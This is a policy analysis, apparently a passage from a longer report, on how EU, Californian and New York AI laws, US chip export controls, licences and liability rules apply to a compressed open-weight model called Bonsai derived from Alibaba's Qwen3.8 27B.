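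The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. The Act defines a provider partly as someone who offers a model "under its own name or trademark", and PrismML markets Bonsai under its own name. A ruling on a renamed and compressed model would clarify how much the name matters in deciding who is a provider. PrismML's training records would show whether it exceeded either limit.

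### The website, the app and the user

The Commission regards the company that uploads a model, not the website that hosts it, as the model's provider. Hugging Face has other duties under EU law, such as handling reports of illegal content, but Bonsai is not illegal content.

When a developer sells an app containing Qwen3.8 27B in the EU, the developer is responsible for the app and Alibaba remains responsible for the original model. If Alibaba had clearly excluded use and distribution of the model in the EU, the developer would become the model's provider. Some companies might prefer to exclude the EU for this reason, but Alibaba's licence for the model doesn't.

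The AI Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A business that uses Bonsai may have some duties, but regulators would probably learn about a breach only from a complaint, an employee or the company's own records.

### American laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting operations used in later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

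Alibaba earns far more than $500 million a year, but Qwen3.8 27B would have needed about 17 times as much computation to reach the law's threshold. PrismML would probably fall outside the law even if it compressed a model that did reach the threshold, because the law applies to developers who themselves use that much computation or plan to.

California's lawmakers chose this narrow scope deliberately. In the July 2025 press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, described it as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can guide later policy. The law will produce little evidence about models like Bonsai because nobody has to report on them.

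New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law on advanced models, and that all three states' laws mainly cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

### What Kaplan's figures mean for the thresholds

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations now seems to miss many of the strongest models too. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these were among the most capable in the world when they were released.

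backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and error. That makes it comparable to California's threshold, which also counts this stage. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

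If Anthropic's larger models exceed the threshold in SB 53, the company must still have a safety plan. But the law would require a report only on those models, not on the Claude models below the threshold. California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year from 2027, so the state has a regular opportunity to correct this.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers many of these models. It could also be less excessive than critics suggest. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ in late November. He argued that it was about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers. By Kaplan's figures, many of those models are less than ten times above the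 threshold. The concern about smaller developers remains, since the estimate for Qwen3.8 27B is close to 10²⁵.

Kaplan's figures also suggest that training a strong model could soon take no more computation than training Qwen3.8 27B did. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that better algorithms make training 2.8 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 5.8 × 10²⁴ in a little under three years. Other developers would have to learn the same methods, and the model might still be too large for a laptop. But a fixed threshold would miss new models as capable as some of the best models of 2026, whether or not anyone compressed them.

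Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which includes many experiments besides the final training run. A company may therefore need a very large cluster to discover how to train a good model with little computation. Governments could learn something from watching such clusters, even if the final run falls below every threshold.

### Export controls on chips and weights

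The United States restricts exports of chips partly by a score called total processing performance:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

A chip's score is its highest result at any precision. Under a rule from October 2023, a chip not meant for data centres needs permission for export to China and some other countries if it scores 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card performs about 838 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 6,700. The speed at which an iPhone processes a prompt with Bonsai would give a score of only about 100, even if every operation used 16-bit numbers. The iPhone chip's peak speed is higher, but would still score far below the limit.

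The rule therefore covers the most powerful gaming cards, but not phones or ordinary laptops. It also does not affect someone who buys an RTX 5090 in the United States and uses it there.

Even where the rule applies, it does little to stop people from running small models. Nvidia made a version of the card for China, the RTX 5090 D, that scores just under 4,800. The score measures how fast a card does arithmetic, but memory speed limits how fast local models run. The Chinese card kept the original's memory, so it should run these models almost as fast. A later version has less memory, but its 24 GB is still four times the size of Bonsai 2.

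Export rules don't stop PrismML from publishing the weights either. American export controls generally don't apply to software that anyone can download for free. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling the export of some model weights, but it exempted published weights and applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

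### What a licence can forbid

A developer can also set rules in a licence. Alibaba and PrismML use Apache 2.0, which permits any use. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. Someone who uses the model for fraud but keeps the file on their own laptop breaks none of these conditions.

Alibaba uses a stricter licence for its largest Qwen3.8 model. Companies that sell certain AI services built on it need separate permission once their revenue passes $50 million in 12 months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026). This requirement protects Alibaba's business but does nothing to prevent fraud or other misuse. The EU would probably not consider the licence open-source, because some commercial users must pay.

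Other licences restrict harmful uses. Meta's Llama licences ban uses such as fraud and weapons development. Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models allowed Google to restrict a user "remotely or otherwise", but this would work only on Google's own servers.

Normally, only the rights owner can enforce such a licence. The owner must first discover the breach, and can then demand that the user stop, or sue. This is realistic against a company with a public product. For example, if Alibaba's licence banned compressed versions, PrismML could not safely build a business on them. But the owner would have no evidence against a private user running the model offline unless someone traced the user's output back to the model.

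Copyright may not protect a model's weights. In March 2025, an American appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author. A computer calculates the weights, but developers choose the training text and the design, and a court might consider those choices enough human authorship. If it didn't, a licence might bind only people who had agreed to it, and not someone who got the file from a friend. A ruling on copied weights would settle whether usage rules also bind people who get a model from someone else.

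Alibaba could ban the most dangerous uses without losing the EU's open-source exemption, because the European Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions. The ban might discourage careful companies but would have little effect on criminals.

### Rules that would reach further

Lawmakers could change who has duties instead of only changing the threshold. The table shows whom four kinds of rule would cover in the Bonsai case, assuming the adopting country could enforce them.

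| Rule | Alibaba | PrismML | Offline user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold based on tested abilities | If the model is dangerous enough | If the rule includes modified models | No |
| Duties based on company size | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Basic standards for every developer | Yes | Probably | No |
| Liability for harmful use | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |

Tested abilities are a better guide to danger than computation, since a rule based on them can cover a small model that is good enough to help with an attack. A draft federal bill from Anthropic moves toward such a rule. It would allow the government to block a model that threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)). Only the Commerce Department would have that power, according to Tom's Hardware's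 *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The bill is not law. Anthropic has shared the draft with a few congressional offices, according to a statement from its head of federal affairs quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

This kind of rule would help only if someone tested the model, including versions with its refusals removed, before its developer published the weights. Nobody has shown that Bonsai could cause harm on the scale described in Anthropic's draft, so such a rule might well not apply to it. Testing Bonsai on biology and hacking, with its refusals removed, would show more clearly whether it would. The rule would not cover the smaller frauds and threats that a local model can already help with.

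Company size is easier to measure. A rule based only on revenue would cover every model from Alibaba or Anthropic, however efficiently they trained it. That would solve much of the problem with Kaplan's figures, but it would leave small companies free to publish dangerous models.

In November, California officials recommended basic safety standards for all AI companies, independent tests at every stage of development, and the power to order emergency shutdowns (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If California adopted these standards and applied them to companies that modify models, it could require PrismML to test whether Bonsai still refuses harmful requests. An emergency shutdown would work on a hosted model but not on copies of Bonsai on private devices.

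The state would also need enough qualified testers. California has passed laws to set up independent testing organisations and a register of AI auditors, but the register does not have to operate fully until January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

**Liability** can also apply to developers, but lawmakers have been reluctant to extend it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California dropped some liability provisions from SB 53 before passing it. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product, but only if a company puts it on the market after 9 December 2026, so Bonsai 2 is not covered. The directive also covers harm from defects, and a fraud victim would have trouble showing that a model was defective because it wrote a convincing e-mail at a criminal's request.

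Liability for users is the only one of these rules that applies to the person running the model on a laptop, and much of it already exists. Laws against fraud, threats and blackmail apply whatever software someone uses. Since May 2025, American federal law has also made it a crime to publish certain fake intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. Prosecutors don't have to identify the offender's model, as long as they can prove who published the image.

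Criminal law works best when authorities can reach the offender and the harm is limited. It does little to deter a fraud gang in a country that won't cooperate, and prosecution after a biological attack would come too late. For those cases, governments have to rely on rules that apply before developers release a model, or on defences that work whichever model the attacker uses.
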